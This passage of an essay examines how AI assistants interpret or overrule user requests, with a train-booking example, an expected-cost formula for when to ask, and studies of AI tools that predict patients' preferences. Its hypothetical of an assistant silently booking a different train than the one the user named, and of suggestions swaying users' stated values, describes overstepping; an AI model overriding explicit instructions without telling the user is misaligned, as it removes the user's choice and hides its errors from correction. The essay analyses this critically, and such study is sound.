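OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly requires a model working on a long task by itself to stay within a scope the user has agreed to.

The boundary between interpreting a request and overruling it isn't sharp, because nearly every request leaves something out. Anthropic says it generally prefers principles to fixed rules because models can apply rules badly in situations nobody foresaw. The drawback is that a user can't know exactly how far Claude will go in interpreting her request.

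Requests about how to handle later requests are harder. The woman who watches videos at night might tell her assistant in the afternoon to refuse her any videos after ten, even if she asks. The *Model Spec* normally lets a user's later instruction replace a conflicting earlier one, so if she asked at eleven, she would get her video. Dworkin gave Margo's earlier wish priority because Margo had lost the ability to reconsider it, but this woman can still reconsider hers. Yet if she can cancel the arrangement with one sentence, she can't use the assistant to bind herself, which was the point of asking. The assistant could suggest a compromise in the afternoon, such as a ten-minute wait before any video, which would let her change her mind at night but keep her from acting on impulse.

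### Asking, showing or acting silently

If an assistant suspects that its user wants something other than what he said, it can ask him, show him its inference and let him correct it, or act on the inference without telling him. For example, a man might ask for a ticket on the 6 a.m. train after missing three of his last four early trains.

| Design | What the assistant does | How a mistake comes to light |
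|---|---|---|
| Ask | Checks whether he would like a later train | He says no |
| Show | Says it suspects he would prefer the 8 a.m. because he keeps missing early trains, and offers both | He explains that his baby was ill on those mornings |
| Act silently | Books the 8 a.m. | He arrives at the station at 5.45 |

Asking about everything would be exhausting, so the assistant needs some way to decide when to stop. Let *p* be the probability that its inference is right, *L* the cost to the man if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of interrupting him. Acting without asking has the lower expected cost when

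(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*

For instance, the assistant may be 90% sure that he wants an aisle seat. If a wrong seat would annoy him as much as five questions, the expected annoyance from guessing is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 questions. That is less than the annoyance of being asked one question, so the assistant should pick the aisle. If the wrong train would be as bad as 300 questions, the expected annoyance from guessing with the same 90% confidence is 30 questions, and the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.7% sure.

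The man never mentioned a seat, but he did name a train. According to the formula, a sufficiently accurate assistant should book the 8 a.m. anyway, because the left side falls to zero as *p* approaches 1. Anyone who thinks he is entitled to take a train he will probably miss has to add a penalty for overruling him that doesn't shrink as the inference improves. The size of that penalty is a moral question that an assistant can't settle from his travel history.

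Overriding people without telling them also makes inferences worse over time. If the man never learns that the assistant changed his booking, he can't tell it about the baby, and the assistant may count his presence on the 8 a.m. train as proof that it was right.

Showing him the inference avoids this but may influence his answer. Wu's participants defended choices they had never made, and a man whose assistant tells him he isn't a morning person may come to agree. Researchers at the National University of Singapore are building a tool for medical decisions that uses this design. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the tool learns a person's priorities through imagined scenarios, then shows which values each suggestion is based on and where those values conflict. Agreement between an early prototype and its users was 86.7%.

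In a related study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), people went through five rounds of discussion with an AI agent about their future care. Their stated tolerance for pain hardly changed, but their concern about cost changed more, especially after scenarios about money or depending on others. They may have noticed something they had overlooked, or the agent's suggestions may have swayed them. Comparing them with people who saw the same scenarios without the suggestions would help distinguish these explanations. A simpler precaution is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

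The same design could also leave fewer patients in S's position. Earp and colleagues like a suggestion by two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that a predictor could draft someone's advance directive while she is still well. She would correct the draft and sign it, so her doctors would have her decision instead of a guess. This is an improvement only if she reads the draft. A long, fluent document in her own style would be easy to sign without thinking, and her doctors could not tell that she had done so.
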